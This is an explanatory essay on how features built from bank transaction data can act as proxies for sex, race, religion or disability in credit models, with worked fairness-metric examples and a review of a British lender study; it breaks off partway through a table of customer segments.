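# Proxy Features and Class Imbalance in Credit Models Built on Bank Transactions

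## From bank transactions to a lending decision

A transaction-based credit model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan from features of their bank records, such as wages, rent, shopping, days overdrawn and bounced payments. Automated scoring spread through consumer lending in the 1970s and 1980s, and for most of the time since then it has relied on credit bureau files about past borrowing. Bank records are a newer input and reveal much more, which makes them useful to lenders but also raises questions of fairness. When a model turns these records into a lending decision, an ordinary-looking feature can act as a proxy for sex, race, age or disability. The model can also misjudge risk more badly for some groups than for others because few borrowers default.

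### What a credit bureau file leaves out

A credit bureau (in Britain, a credit reference agency) collects reports from lenders on the accounts a person has opened, how much of each credit limit is in use, late payments, debts in collection and bankruptcies. The file can lag the borrower's circumstances by up to 45 days, according to Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US nonprofit FinRegLab that JP Morgan Chase and Capital One helped to fund. It has no consistent measure of income or savings and often omits rent and utility bills. It also contains little about people who have borrowed little. Zhao and Cochran cite estimates by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, that 2.7% of American adults had no bureau file at the end of 2020 and another 9.8% had one that could not support a score, about 32 million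 people together. In Britain, a lender may also report to one agency and not another. In February 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, proposed requiring any lender that shares data with one designated agency to share it with all of them.

Bank records show an applicant's income, reserves and regular bills almost in real time. They also have gaps, since an applicant may link one account and leave out another, and they arrive as raw lines of text, whereas credit bureaus have had decades to standardise their data. Bank data adds only modest accuracy for people who already have a decent bureau file. Zhao and Cochran simulated a lender that accepts applicants up to a predicted default risk of 3%. A conventional model using bureau data approved 65.2% of applicants. Adding bank data raised that rate by half a percentage point, and adding bank data while also switching to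 machine learning raised it by three points. The sample included few people with little or no credit history. Zhao and Cochran believe the measured benefit would have been larger with more of them, but they could not test this.

### Who uses the records

Lenders get the records through open banking, in which a bank passes a customer's transaction data, with the customer's consent, to an authorised third party over a standard software connection. Murray and Buckenham's research note for the FCA, *Open Banking and Open Finance in the UK* (2025), puts the number of active UK users at about 13.3 million in March 2025. Open Banking Limited, which oversees the UK system, gives over 17 million active connections for January 2026 in *Unlocking the everyday* (2026) and over 18 million in a later article, *Using real-time data to inform more confident credit decisions*. These figures are a poor guide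 to lending, because the 2025 count includes people who only make payments and no public data break the totals down by use.

Salad, a British social enterprise that lends employees £500 to £2,000, had lent £164 million to over 112,000 customers using open banking data, according to its own figures in an Open Banking Limited case study. In the United States, Zhao and Cochran found adoption concentrated among large banks and financial technology firms. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *AI Rewrites Lending for Borrowers FICO Scores Miss* that Chase and PayPal have announced links with suppliers of bank account data such as Nova Credit.

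Access to bank data may get more expensive in the United States. In August 2026 the CFPB was moving to lift its ban on banks charging third parties for customer data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center...* (2026). The Trump administration was then reviewing the proposal, Berry (2026) reports in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*. In Britain, the FCA's *Open finance roadmap* would extend data sharing beyond bank accounts to other financial products, starting with small-business lending and mortgages.

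### From account to score

Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*, used data from a British social lender that typically lends £500 to £1,000, mainly to public sector workers, and requires no credit score. Once an applicant consents, the lender pulls the history of their current account. Each line has a date, an amount, a balance and a short description. For roughly 100,000 applicants, this came to more than 180 million transactions. Kim and colleagues modelled signs of financial vulnerability rather than default, but they built the sort of features a lender would put into a credit model.

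Raw records need cleaning before use. In the American data, a company called an aggregator collects records from many banks. It usually gets at least 90 days of history when the customer first gives permission, and it stops updating the records if the firm that requested them stops using them. Zhao and Cochran therefore had to find periods with no missing transactions, then calculate each day's closing balance from a known balance and the transactions. They also kept only people who had an account with six months of history and at least two deposits, five payments and $500 of outgoings in every 31-day window. This rule removed 31% of the original sample, including some people on lower incomes, so an applicant's banking habits can determine whether a lender can score the account.

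Next, software sorts each transaction into a category such as salary, refund, rent or groceries, mostly from its description. An outside firm's algorithm did this for both the British data, which had 56 categories, and the American data, which had 64. Any sorting mistakes carry through to whatever the lender computes afterwards.

The lender then turns the sorted transactions into features, which are single numbers or yes/no flags describing the applicant. The definitions involve a surprising number of judgement calls:

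- **Income regularity.** Kim and colleagues call a salary consistent if more than 70% of it arrives in the same ten-day window every month, or the same three-day window every week. They leave out sums under £100 and multiples of £10, on the reasoning that these are mostly transfers from friends and family.
- **Overdraft days.** They count the average number of days a month that the account spends overdrawn. Two thirds of the applicants (67.4%) had at least one such day a month in more than half of their months.
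- **Returned direct debits.** These are pre-arranged payments that the bank rejects, usually for lack of funds. Some 28.3% of applicants averaged one or more a month. In the American data Zhao and Cochran searched descriptions for phrases like "NSF FEE" (non-sufficient funds) and counted days rather than fees, because banks differ in how often they retry a cheque and what they charge.
- **Spending by category.** This is the monthly average for groceries, transport, eating out, gambling and so on.

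Some features describe change over time. Kim and colleagues measure how much income varies by dividing the standard deviation σ of monthly income by its mean μ to get c = σ/μ, then computing √(c² / (1 + c²)), which runs from 0 to 1. Someone averaging £1,500 a month with a standard deviation of £300 scores 0.20, and someone whose standard deviation equals their mean scores 0.71. Zhao and Cochran combined such measures across account types and time windows to produce 1,976 features.

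To train a model, the lender needs past loans with a known outcome. Zhao and Cochran marked a loan as defaulted if, within 12 months of opening, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote the debt off or seized the home or car securing it. A longer window would include more defaults, but also more that stem from events after the application, which no feature could have predicted. About 2.2% of the loans defaulted, a class imbalance that can itself distort predicted risk. The data also excludes people whom every lender turned down, because they have no loan to repay, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

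The traditional method is logistic regression, which gives every feature x a weight b and adds them up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, and training finds the weights that best fit the past loans. Zhao and Cochran's logistic models typically used 10 to 20 features. Their machine learning alternative, XGBoost, adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. It can use far more features but is harder to explain. Either method predicts a risk for each new applicant, and the lender approves applicants whose risk is below a cutoff and rejects the rest.

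### Different treatment and different outcomes

Most countries forbid lenders from holding protected characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability and religion against an applicant, though the list varies by country. The obvious way to comply is to train a blind model, which does not use these characteristics as inputs, rather than an aware model, which does. The British lender in Kim and colleagues' study records applicants' sex for identity checks but does not use it in credit decisions.

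Leaving a trait such as sex out of a credit model prevents the most direct kind of discrimination, in which a lender treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because one is a woman. American lawyers call this disparate treatment. Leaving the trait out does not prevent what they call disparate impact, in which a rule that applies identically to everyone turns down far more people in one group. A requirement of six months' steady wages from one employer does not mention disability or sex, but it could easily exclude a larger share of disabled people, or of women returning from maternity leave. Whether such an outcome is unlawful depends on the lender's reasons and on the jurisdiction, but the gap between groups has to be measured before that question can be argued.

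### Four measures on one example

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan. A crude model gives each applicant a predicted default risk of either 10% or 60%, and the lender approves everyone at 10%. Default rates this high are unrealistic for most lenders, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Approved (predicted risk 10%) | 400 | 300 |
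| – repay | 360 | 270 |
| – default | 40 | 30 |
| Rejected (predicted risk 60%) | 100 | 200 |
| – would have repaid | 40 | 80 |
| – would have defaulted | 60 | 120 |

A real lender never learns the last two rows, so in practice an auditor can only estimate the measures that depend on them.

The **adverse impact ratio** is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. Group B's rate is 60% and group A's is 80%, so the ratio is 0.75. The ratio does not account for who would have repaid.

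The **equal opportunity difference** is the gap between groups in the share of good applicants, meaning those who would repay, whom the lender approves. Here the lender approves 360 of the 400 good applicants in group A (90%) and 270 of the 350 in group B (77%), a difference of 13 percentage points. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) favours a stricter criterion called separation, which also compares the share of eventual defaulters whom the lender approves (here 40% in group A and 20% in group B). It does so because applicants are hurt both by a wrong refusal, which loses them an opportunity, and by a wrong approval, which leaves them in debt with a damaged record.

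**Calibration** means that predicted default rates match observed ones. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, 40 of the 400 in group A and 30 of the 300 in group B default, which is 10% in each group. The 60% predictions also match the observed rates in both groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated for each. If 45 of the 300 in group B had defaulted, the observed rate would have been 15%, and the model would have understated their risk.

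The **AUC** (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with a tie counting as half. Across both groups, 180 of the 250 defaulters (72%) are in the 60% band and 630 of the 750 repayers (84%) are in the 10% band. The defaulter ranks as riskier in 0.72 × 0.84 = 0.605 of pairs, and the two tie in another 0.35, so the AUC is 0.605 + 0.35/2 = 0.78. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

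The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it would be the same if every risk were half as large. It is also a poor guide to fairness. The AUC is 0.75 in group A and 0.79 in group B, so the model ranks people slightly better in group B, where it turns away more good applicants. Zhao and Cochran's logistic regression on bureau data reached 0.865. Adding bank data raised this by 0.003, using machine learning without bank data raised it by 0.018, and doing both raised it by 0.020, so in this sample the change of method mattered much more than the change of data.

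### Why the measures conflict

The model in the example is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. The gaps arise because 30% of group B would default, compared with 20% of group A, so more of group B falls in the risky band.

Suppose the lender equalizes approval rates by accepting another 100 people, chosen at random from group B's rejected applicants. The adverse impact ratio rises to 1, and the equal opportunity difference almost disappears because 89% of group B's good applicants (310 of 350) now get a loan. But 60 of the extra 100 borrowers default, which raises group B's default rate to 22.5%, compared with 10% in group A. The lender now approves 60% of group B's eventual defaulters, compared with 40% of group A's. It also treats the groups differently by applying a separate rule to each.

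No cleverer choice of cutoffs gets round this. Write r for the number of people in a group who would repay, d for the number who would default, t for the share of repayers the lender approves and f for the share of defaulters it approves. Among the group's approved borrowers, the number of defaults per repayment is then

(f × d) / (t × r)

In the example, the ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants is 40/360 in group A and 30/270 in group B, both one ninth. If the lender instead approves the same share of repayers (t) and the same share of defaulters (f) in both groups, any difference in this ratio comes from d/r, the ratio of defaulters to repayers among all applicants. Because d/r is 1/4 in group A and 3/7 in group B, group B's approved borrowers must default more often. If the lender requires equal default rates among the people it approves, t and f cannot both match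 across the groups unless the groups have the same underlying default rate or the model approves no defaulters. Even a model that made no mistakes would approve 400 people in group A and 350 in group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.875.

Fairness criteria typically conflict when a lender must meet them exactly. Kozodoi and colleagues, who cite a 2017 paper by Chouldechova for this conflict, tested a range of fairness corrections on seven real credit datasets. They found that a lender could approximately satisfy several criteria at once, and could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level while giving up fairly little profit.

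## What makes a feature a proxy

A blind model can approve far more people in one group than in another for two quite different reasons. Its features may measure how well people can repay, and one group may be worse placed to do so. Or the features may give away which group each applicant belongs to, so that the model ends up predicting from the group after all. A feature that gives away the group in this way is a proxy. In a credit model, a proxy has three properties:

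1. It is more common, or tends to be higher, in one protected group than in another.
2. It predicts default.
3. It predicts default at least partly because it reveals the group.

Many features differ between groups and predict default without being proxies. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, illustrate this with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims once the model included each applicant's genetic information. But it is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it would predict claims just as well if the model included each applicant's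 race. Whether a feature is a proxy therefore depends on the trait and the model.

### A supermarket that predicts default

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans, and 10% of group A and 4% of group B default. Bank records show that 80% of group A and 20% of group B use a certain supermarket. Shopping there has no effect on repayment, so within each group, shoppers and non-shoppers default at the same rate.

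A blind model has only the supermarket to go on. The 500 shoppers are 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, so 40 + 4 = 44 of them default, which is 8.8%. The 500 non-shoppers are 100 people from group A and 400 from group B, so 10 + 16 = 26 default, which is 5.2%. The model therefore treats shopping there as a sign of risk. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give the general formula. A blind prediction is an average of the risks in each group, weighted by the chance that someone with those features belongs to it:

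blind risk(x) = Σ risk(x, group) × P(group | x)

For a shopper, this is 10% × 0.8 + 4% × 0.2 = 8.8%. The training data already contain the weights 0.8 and 0.2, so nobody has to program the model to guess people's groups.

If the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, the choice of model matters a great deal:

| Model | Predicted risk | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|
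| Blind, using the supermarket | 8.8% for shoppers, 5.2% for others | 100 (20%) | 400 (80%) |
| Blind, supermarket dropped | 7% for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Aware | 10% in A, 4% in B | 0 | 500 (100%) |

Whether the proxy harms group A, which has the higher default rate, depends on what the lender would do instead. Compared with the aware model, the proxy helps group A, since 100 of its members get loans and 100 members of group B lose them. Compared with dropping the supermarket, the proxy harms nobody, because the model without it refuses everyone. If the cutoff were 8%, the proxy would harm group A. The model without the supermarket would then approve everyone, while the blind model that uses it would refuse all the shoppers, 400 from group A and 100 from group B.

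The 100 shoppers in group B have a true risk of 4%, but the blind model gives them 8.8%, which is worse for them than the 7% or 4% they would get under the alternatives. The 100 non-shoppers in group A get 5.2%, which is better for them than their alternatives of 7% or 10%. So the people this proxy hurts in both comparisons are members of the safer group who resemble the riskier one.

### The same approvals without a proxy

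Returned direct debits now replace the supermarket as the feature. Again, 80% of group A and 20% of group B have it, but this time it predicts default within each group. In both groups, the default rate is 10% for people with a returned payment and 4% for people without one, so the overall rate is 8.8% in group A and 5.2% in group B. The blind model predicts 10% for people with the feature and 4% for people without it. With a 6% cutoff, it approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B, as before.

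The adverse impact ratio, with group B as the reference, is 0.25 in both examples, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Returned payments are not a proxy here because adding each applicant's group to the model would not change any predictions, whereas in the supermarket example it would change all of them.

Lindholm and colleagues construct a similar case for insurance. Expected claims depend on one ordinary feature that correlates with a protected trait, and the trait doesn't help predict claims once the insurer knows the feature. They regard the resulting price as free of proxy discrimination, but it fails all three of the standard group fairness criteria they test, including equal price distributions across groups. They also point out that requiring equal distributions would stop an insurer from using the feature if its customers happened to show the correlation, but would let a competitor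 use it if its customers did not.

Some writers use a wider definition, under which returned payments would also count as a proxy. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires only that a feature correlates with a protected class and influences the model's output. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys a range of definitions and gives an example that counts against the wide ones. A test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using a proxy for race. He also warns that almost any feature correlates at least weakly with something sensitive, so an auditor relying on correlation alone could call nearly every feature a proxy.

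In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the US lender Upstart, objects that the narrower definition ties a feature's status to one outcome. A feature could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of early repayment, even though it reveals the group equally well in both. Sharma prefers to measure how strongly the feature reveals the group, whatever the model predicts. This is easier to apply across many models, but it would flag some features that legitimately help prediction, so Sharma would let lenders use judgement to exempt them. One example is credit scores, which differ between groups but which reviewers have agreed to accept.

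### How much of a feature's weight is borrowed

Most real features fall between the supermarket and the returned payment. A linear model makes it possible to separate the two parts. Let x be 1 for people with the feature and 0 for everyone else, and let g be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Suppose true risk is

risk = a + b·x + c·g

so that b is what the feature adds within a group and c is the extra risk in group A among people with the same x. A blind model has no g. It can only compare the average risk of people with the feature and people without it:

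- with the feature: a + b + c·P(A | x = 1)
- without it: a + c·P(A | x = 0)

The difference between them is the weight the blind model gives the feature:

blind weight = b + c·δ, where δ = P(A | x = 1) − P(A | x = 0)

Statisticians call the extra term c·δ omitted-variable bias. It is the part of the feature's weight that comes from its association with the group. In the supermarket example, b is 0, c is 6 percentage points and δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the weight is 3.6 points, all of it bias. This is the gap between 8.8% and 5.2%. For the returned payments, b is 6 points and c is 0, so none of the weight is bias. If b were 2 points and c were 4, the weight would be 4.4 points, of which 2.4, a little over half, would be bias.

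The part of a feature's weight that comes from its correlation with group can reverse the weight's sign. Suppose the feature lowers risk by 2 points within each group, but group A is 6 points riskier. If the correlation with group adds 3.6 points, a model without group as an input gives the feature a weight of −2 + 3.6 = 1.6 points, so it predicts higher risk for people with the feature when it should predict lower.

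With more features in the model, δ becomes the weight on x in a regression that predicts the group from all the features. Adding or removing another feature can therefore change whether x is a proxy. An analyst can measure how much of x's weight comes from standing in for the group by fitting the model with and without the protected characteristic and comparing the two weights on x. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this pair of regressions to prices and tests the shift in the coefficient.

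The comparison has limits. The formula is exact only for linear models, because in logistic regression the weight on x can change when g enters the model even if x and g are unrelated. Tschantz also notes that when two features predict the outcome equally well, some methods split the weight between them, and either one will then look like a proxy for the other, depending on which the auditor examines first. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which feature is the proxy.

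### Triangulation

A model can also predict the group from a combination of features that each reveal little about it alone. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) calls this triangulation, following earlier work on mortgages.

In the simplest case, many weak signals add up to a proxy. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have some habit, such as paying for a particular streaming service. Guessing people's groups from that one habit is right 60% of the time. With 25 such habits, unrelated to each other within each group, guessing the group that most of the habits point to is right about 85% of the time. With 101 habits, it is right about 98% of the time. Real spending habits overlap, so the gains would be smaller, but the weak signals in Zhao and Cochran's 1,976 features could still add up to a lot.

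In the other form, a combination of features identifies the group. Suppose half of each group rents and half of each group gets paid weekly, so neither fact separates the groups. In group A, though, the renters are the people with weekly pay, and in group B the renters are the people with monthly pay. Both facts together identify the group exactly. A logistic regression with one weight per feature cannot use this pattern, but a decision tree can, by splitting on rent and then on pay. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) includes this idea in its definition, so that a feature can be a proxy only in the context of other features. In its credit example, none of the single women in the data apply for a car loan, so any single car-loan applicant is a man, although marital status alone would not show this.

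This makes it hard to deal with proxies one feature at a time. Someone checking a list of features for suspicious names would catch a flag for women's clothing shops but miss the combination of rent and pay dates. More flexible models are generally better at finding such combinations, but they aren't always more likely to use a given feature. Tschantz points out that a simple model may use a noisy stand-in for a trait where a more flexible model would build an exact stand-in and ignore the noisy one.

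### Hard cases in bank records

Applying the definition to a feature means asking whether it would still predict default among people of the same group, and how much of its weight would remain if group membership were added to the model. The answers below come from reasoning about what each feature records, and only data from a real lender could confirm them.

Returned direct debits are the clearest case of a feature with its own link to repayment, because a bill that bounces for lack of funds is very close to a missed loan instalment. But part of this feature's weight may still come from group differences. If one group has more returned payments and also defaults more for reasons the records do not capture, such as having no relatives who can lend them money, c is above zero and the model will give returned payments too much weight.

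Gambling also has a direct link to default, because losses drain the account. By contrast, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) describes a car insurer's model that uses shopping at a men's clothing store to predict claims. Buying shirts does not cause crashes, so the store predicts claims only by revealing that the customer is a man. Gambling may predict default in both ways, so it matters how the lender defines the feature. Total losses per month measure the drain on the account. Separate flags for bingo and football betting could describe the same losses while revealing much more about the customer's sex and age.

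A flag for child benefit, a state payment to families, may act as a proxy for sex. The benefit suggests dependent children and a small steady income, both of which could affect repayment. But it goes into only one parent's account, so if two parents live together and share their costs equally, the flag separates two people with the same children and the same budget. If mothers receive most of these payments, the flag is nearly equivalent to a flag for being a mother. A model that already includes income and household bills has captured most of what the benefit indicates about ability to repay, so much of the flag's remaining weight may come from the recipient's sex.

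Remittances, meaning regular transfers to family abroad, raise the same problem for national origin. They leave the applicant less money for loan repayments. A lender could account for that by adding them to the applicant's other regular outgoings, so £200 a month sent to Lagos would count the same as £200 a month on a car lease. If the model also has a separate flag for overseas transfers, any weight on that flag needs a justification other than the money the transfers use up. Perhaps people find it harder to cut support for parents than to give up a car, but the lender would need evidence of that.

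Donations to a place of worship are often a stronger signal, because the payee's name may reveal the religion. Only some members of a faith donate by bank transfer, so the feature may correlate weakly with religion overall while identifying the donors' religion almost perfectly. Sharma argues that one such value is enough for a flexible model to treat a subgroup differently, so an average measure of correlation can miss the problem. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, discusses historically Black colleges, which have so few white graduates that a model cannot separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. Mosque donations raise the same difficulty, since hardly any regular donors are non-Muslims. Lam advises removing or replacing the values with no overlap between groups, which need not mean dropping the whole feature.

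Hellman (2025) notes in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that a trait may be part of what it means to belong to the protected group, in which case using the trait is using the group. If the law protects pregnancy and recent childbirth as such, maternity pay is hardly a proxy for the protected characteristic. In the linear model, x and g become almost the same column of data, and no method can divide the weight between them. Speaking about hiring, Prince calls proxy discrimination over pregnancy "essentially inevitable" while US privacy law leaves most data linked to reproductive health unprotected, as quoted in Skadden Fellowships' *Anya Prince Reports on Pregnancy Discrimination and the Rise of AI* (2024). A lender has a legitimate interest in a temporary fall in income, but the income figures already show it.

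### The argument for blindness

When critics accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than men, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that gender was not an input to its model, as the Center for Financial Inclusion recounts. Behind that reply is an argument with three premises:

1. A lender discriminates on a protected characteristic only if the characteristic affects its decisions.
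2. A characteristic can affect a model's decisions only if it is one of the model's inputs.
3. A blind model does not have protected characteristics among its inputs.

The argument that a lender using a blind model does not discriminate fails because of its second premise. The third premise is true by definition. Many people would dispute the first because it leaves out disparate impact, but the argument fails even if they accept it. In the supermarket example, the model's inputs don't include group, but it predicts an 8.8% default rate for shoppers only because most of them belong to group A. If group A's default rate fell to 4%, the prediction for shoppers would also fall to 4%, even if nothing about the supermarket changed.

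If a model is blind to group, changing an applicant's group while leaving their bank records the same never changes the decision. This rules out the plainest form of disparate treatment, but the model still refuses the 100 shoppers in group B because of who else shops where they do.

In the linear formula, blindness works when the borrowed weight c·δ is zero, either because the groups carry the same risk once the model has accounted for its features (c = 0) or because the features do not reveal the group (δ = 0). *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves that, in a causal diagram, leaving out the protected characteristic avoids proxy discrimination if no proxy has a causal influence on any of the model's features. Thousands of features built from years of spending are unlikely to meet either that condition or δ = 0, so blindness on bank data would have to rely mostly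 on c being zero. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model will almost inevitably discriminate by proxy when the forbidden trait contains predictive information that permitted data cannot supply more directly, and they list collecting better direct data among the possible remedies.

The evidence from credit data is more mixed than the theory. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) removed gender from a credit dataset and trained a model to recover it from the remaining features, including financial ones. The result shows that those features contained information about gender, but not that a model trained to predict default would use much of it, which also depends on how much risk differs between men and women. Hurlin and colleagues tested scoring models on a database of retail borrowers. The models failed their fairness tests when gender was an input, and most passed when it was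 removed. Some highly non-linear models still failed, and the results depended heavily on the training settings. Removing gender was often enough on that dataset, but the exceptions are what we would expect if models can infer gender from combinations of other features.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing the protected characteristic fails because other features encode the same information. Removing the obvious proxies as well has the same problem, and Prince and Schwarcz expect a model without the intuitive proxies to use less intuitive ones. It is also unclear which features a lender should remove, since *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". Under a definition based on correlation alone, the lender might have little left to predict with.

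### Features with a real causal link to repayment

Many people who accept that blindness is not enough still object to treating every correlated feature as suspect. They consider a feature legitimate if it affects or directly measures someone's ability to repay, even if it is more common in one group. They argue that a lender that ignored returned direct debits would charge people who pay their bills for the defaults of people who do not, including careful payers in the poorer group. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish proxy discrimination from a disparate impact that is "merely fortuitous". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) interprets them as placing such cases in the broader category of indirect discrimination, so the cases may still be unlawful for other reasons.

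Lam explains this position in causal terms. A feature such as education can be connected to creditworthiness by two routes. The legitimate route is education's effect on a person's ability to repay. The illegitimate route arises because race affects both education and ability to repay, so education predicts repayment partly by revealing race. A feature connected only by the illegitimate route, such as a person's name or taste in music, should stay out of the model. Lam considers bank cash flow, like traditional credit data, a measure of creditworthiness that does not act as a proxy.

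I think this is right about the principle but too favorable to bank data. A causal link means that b is above zero, which justifies a weight of b. The blind model uses a weight of b + c·δ, and the causal link doesn't justify the c·δ term. Lam's diagram removes that term by assuming that creditworthiness fully explains any difference in default between groups, and that cash flow measures creditworthiness without revealing anything else.

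That is plausible for balances and returned payments, but much less so for a flag for overseas transfers or donations to a mosque.

In Hellman's example of unintentional redlining, a bank's race-blind model uses zip codes to predict repayment and, as a result, turns down Black and Latino applicants disproportionately. Zip code would still predict repayment after controlling for race, because it also tracks wealth and income. Hellman reads Prince and Schwarcz as counting a feature as a proxy only when all of its predictive power comes from the group, and objects that zip code would then not count. However, their article requires only that the feature's usefulness derive from the group "at least in part". Under that definition, zip code is a proxy to the extent that its weight shrinks when race is added to the model.

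A deeper disagreement is about where the causal link comes from. Hellman describes a family of theories in which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains its connection with the group. Suppose employers have long underpaid one group, whose members now spend more days overdrawn, and suppose overdrawn days predict default equally well for everyone. The borrowed weight is zero, so overdrawn days are a proxy under the historical definition but not the statistical one. The historical definition also gives awkward results. It would probably not count membership of the Facebook group for people with a genetic condition as a proxy, since such people would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. Hellman concludes that nobody can choose between these definitions without first saying what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others.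 The choice determines whether a lender need only remove the borrowed weight from overdrawn days or must also justify using the feature.

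## What bank transactions reveal about the account holder

A feature can take on weight from a protected characteristic only to the extent that it reveals that characteristic, which δ measured in the linear model. Kim and colleagues used the British lender's data to test how much bank records reveal about account holders. They could check their predictions of sex because this lender, unlike most lenders, records it.

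### Predicting the applicant's traits

The lender's files did not list children, disabilities or caring duties, so Kim and colleagues inferred these from benefit payments into the account. They counted anyone who received child benefits as having a child, and treated disability and carer's benefits the same way. They then trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forest models on over 100 features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

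The training data covered three months for 80% of the applicants. The test data covered the other 20% during the following three months, so a model had to work on new people in a later period. For training, they dropped people at random from the larger group until both groups were the same size, a form of resampling. They left the test data in its natural proportions. The AUCs were high:

| Trait | Share of applicants | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
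|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | 74% | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Has a child | 37.5% | 0.824 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Has a disability | 8% | 0.796 | 0.885 | 0.864 |
| Is a carer | 2.5% | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.918 |

The same methods did slightly worse at predicting signs of financial difficulty that a lender would want to foresee, with a best AUC of 0.884 for returned direct debits and 0.870 for payments to insolvency firms. In this dataset, transactions predicted the account holder's sex at least as well as they predicted financial difficulty.

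The figures for children, disability and caring are weaker evidence than the figure for sex, because they only show how well a model can predict receipt of a benefit. A father whose partner receives the child benefit counts as childless, and a disabled person who claims no benefits counts as not disabled. Some carers receive disability benefits on behalf of the person they look after, and they can't be told apart from disabled applicants in the data. The lender also has little need for a model here, because the benefit payment is already on the statement.

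### Why a high AUC can still mean many wrong guesses

The random forest had an AUC of 0.945 for carers, which looks like the best result in the table, but its precision was only 0.573. Precision is normally the share of flagged people who have the trait. Here it seems to be the average of that share and the share of unflagged people who aren't carers, because the published accuracy, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) are consistent with each other only if precision was calculated that way.

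Of every 1,000 applicants, 25 are carers. The published figures imply that the model finds about 22 of them but also flags about 137 of the other 975, so only 14% of the people it flags are carers. The same calculation for the random forest gives 24% for disability and 73% for having a child. About 95% of the applicants that XGBoost labelled as women were women, and about 60% of those it labelled as men were men.

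These shares show how much a model could use a trait it isn't given. Suppose the model uses a yes/no flag for accounts that look like a woman's. About 95% of flagged applicants are women, compared with 40% of the rest, a difference (δ) of about 0.55. If women and men with the same finances differed in default rate by 6 percentage points, the flag would bring about 3.3 of those points into the model. A flag for accounts that look like a carer's has a δ of only 0.13, so the same 6-point difference would bring in 0.8 points. A feature can therefore identify a rare trait with a high AUC and still be a weak proxy for it.

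### The features that carried the predictions

Kim and colleagues calculated each feature's importance in XGBoost, meaning its share of the model's total improvement in separating the two groups. In predicting sex, "has a child" had an importance of 0.611, far higher than that of any other feature. Spending on fashion and beauty and having pet insurance each had 0.013, buy-now-pay-later borrowing 0.011 and gambling 0.010.

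The model uses more than child benefit to predict sex. The importance of the child benefit flag does not show how accurate the flag would be on its own. The later slides for Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos's *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged* report a correlation of 0.362 between being a woman and having a child. If both are yes/no flags, about 48% of women and 8% of men have child benefits, and the flag alone would have an AUC of about 0.70. The rest of the model's 0.917 has to come from other features, most of which predict little individually, through the kind of triangulation described above. The study does not report a version of the model without the flag, so it does not show how much the account reveals about applicants who get no child benefit.

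The other predictions depended on facts that a blind lender would not use. Sex was the most important feature in predicting who has a child (0.489), ahead of living with parents (0.077) and spending on children and school (0.064). Sex and living with parents both come from the application form, so the 0.917 for having a child overstates how well transactions alone would predict it. Being a carer was the most important feature in predicting disability (0.253), and having a disability was the most important in predicting caring (0.252). One household's benefits can produce both labels, so these two results may partly reflect the same payments.

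### A segment of women, found without using sex

Lenders also sort customers into segments to decide what to market to them or what terms to offer. Kim and colleagues did this with k-means clustering, which has no outcome to predict. They first compressed the features into 15 combinations that kept 78.1% of the variation. The algorithm then placed five centre points among the applicants, assigned each person to the nearest one, moved each centre to the average of its members and repeated this until the groups settled. Sex was not an input. Kim and colleagues calculated the share of women in each segment afterwards:

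| Segment, as named in the study | Share of applicants | Women (rounded) | Child benefits a month | Salary a month | Returned direct debits a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Credit User | 19.4% | 70% | £0 | £1,587 | 1.1 |
| The Financially Resilient | 15.9% | 50% | £0.40 | £1,651 | 0.9 |
| The Financially Secure | 19.0% | 80% | £95 | £1,825 | 0.4 |
| The Young and Challenged | 16.7% | 60% | £1 | £1,314 | 0.5 |
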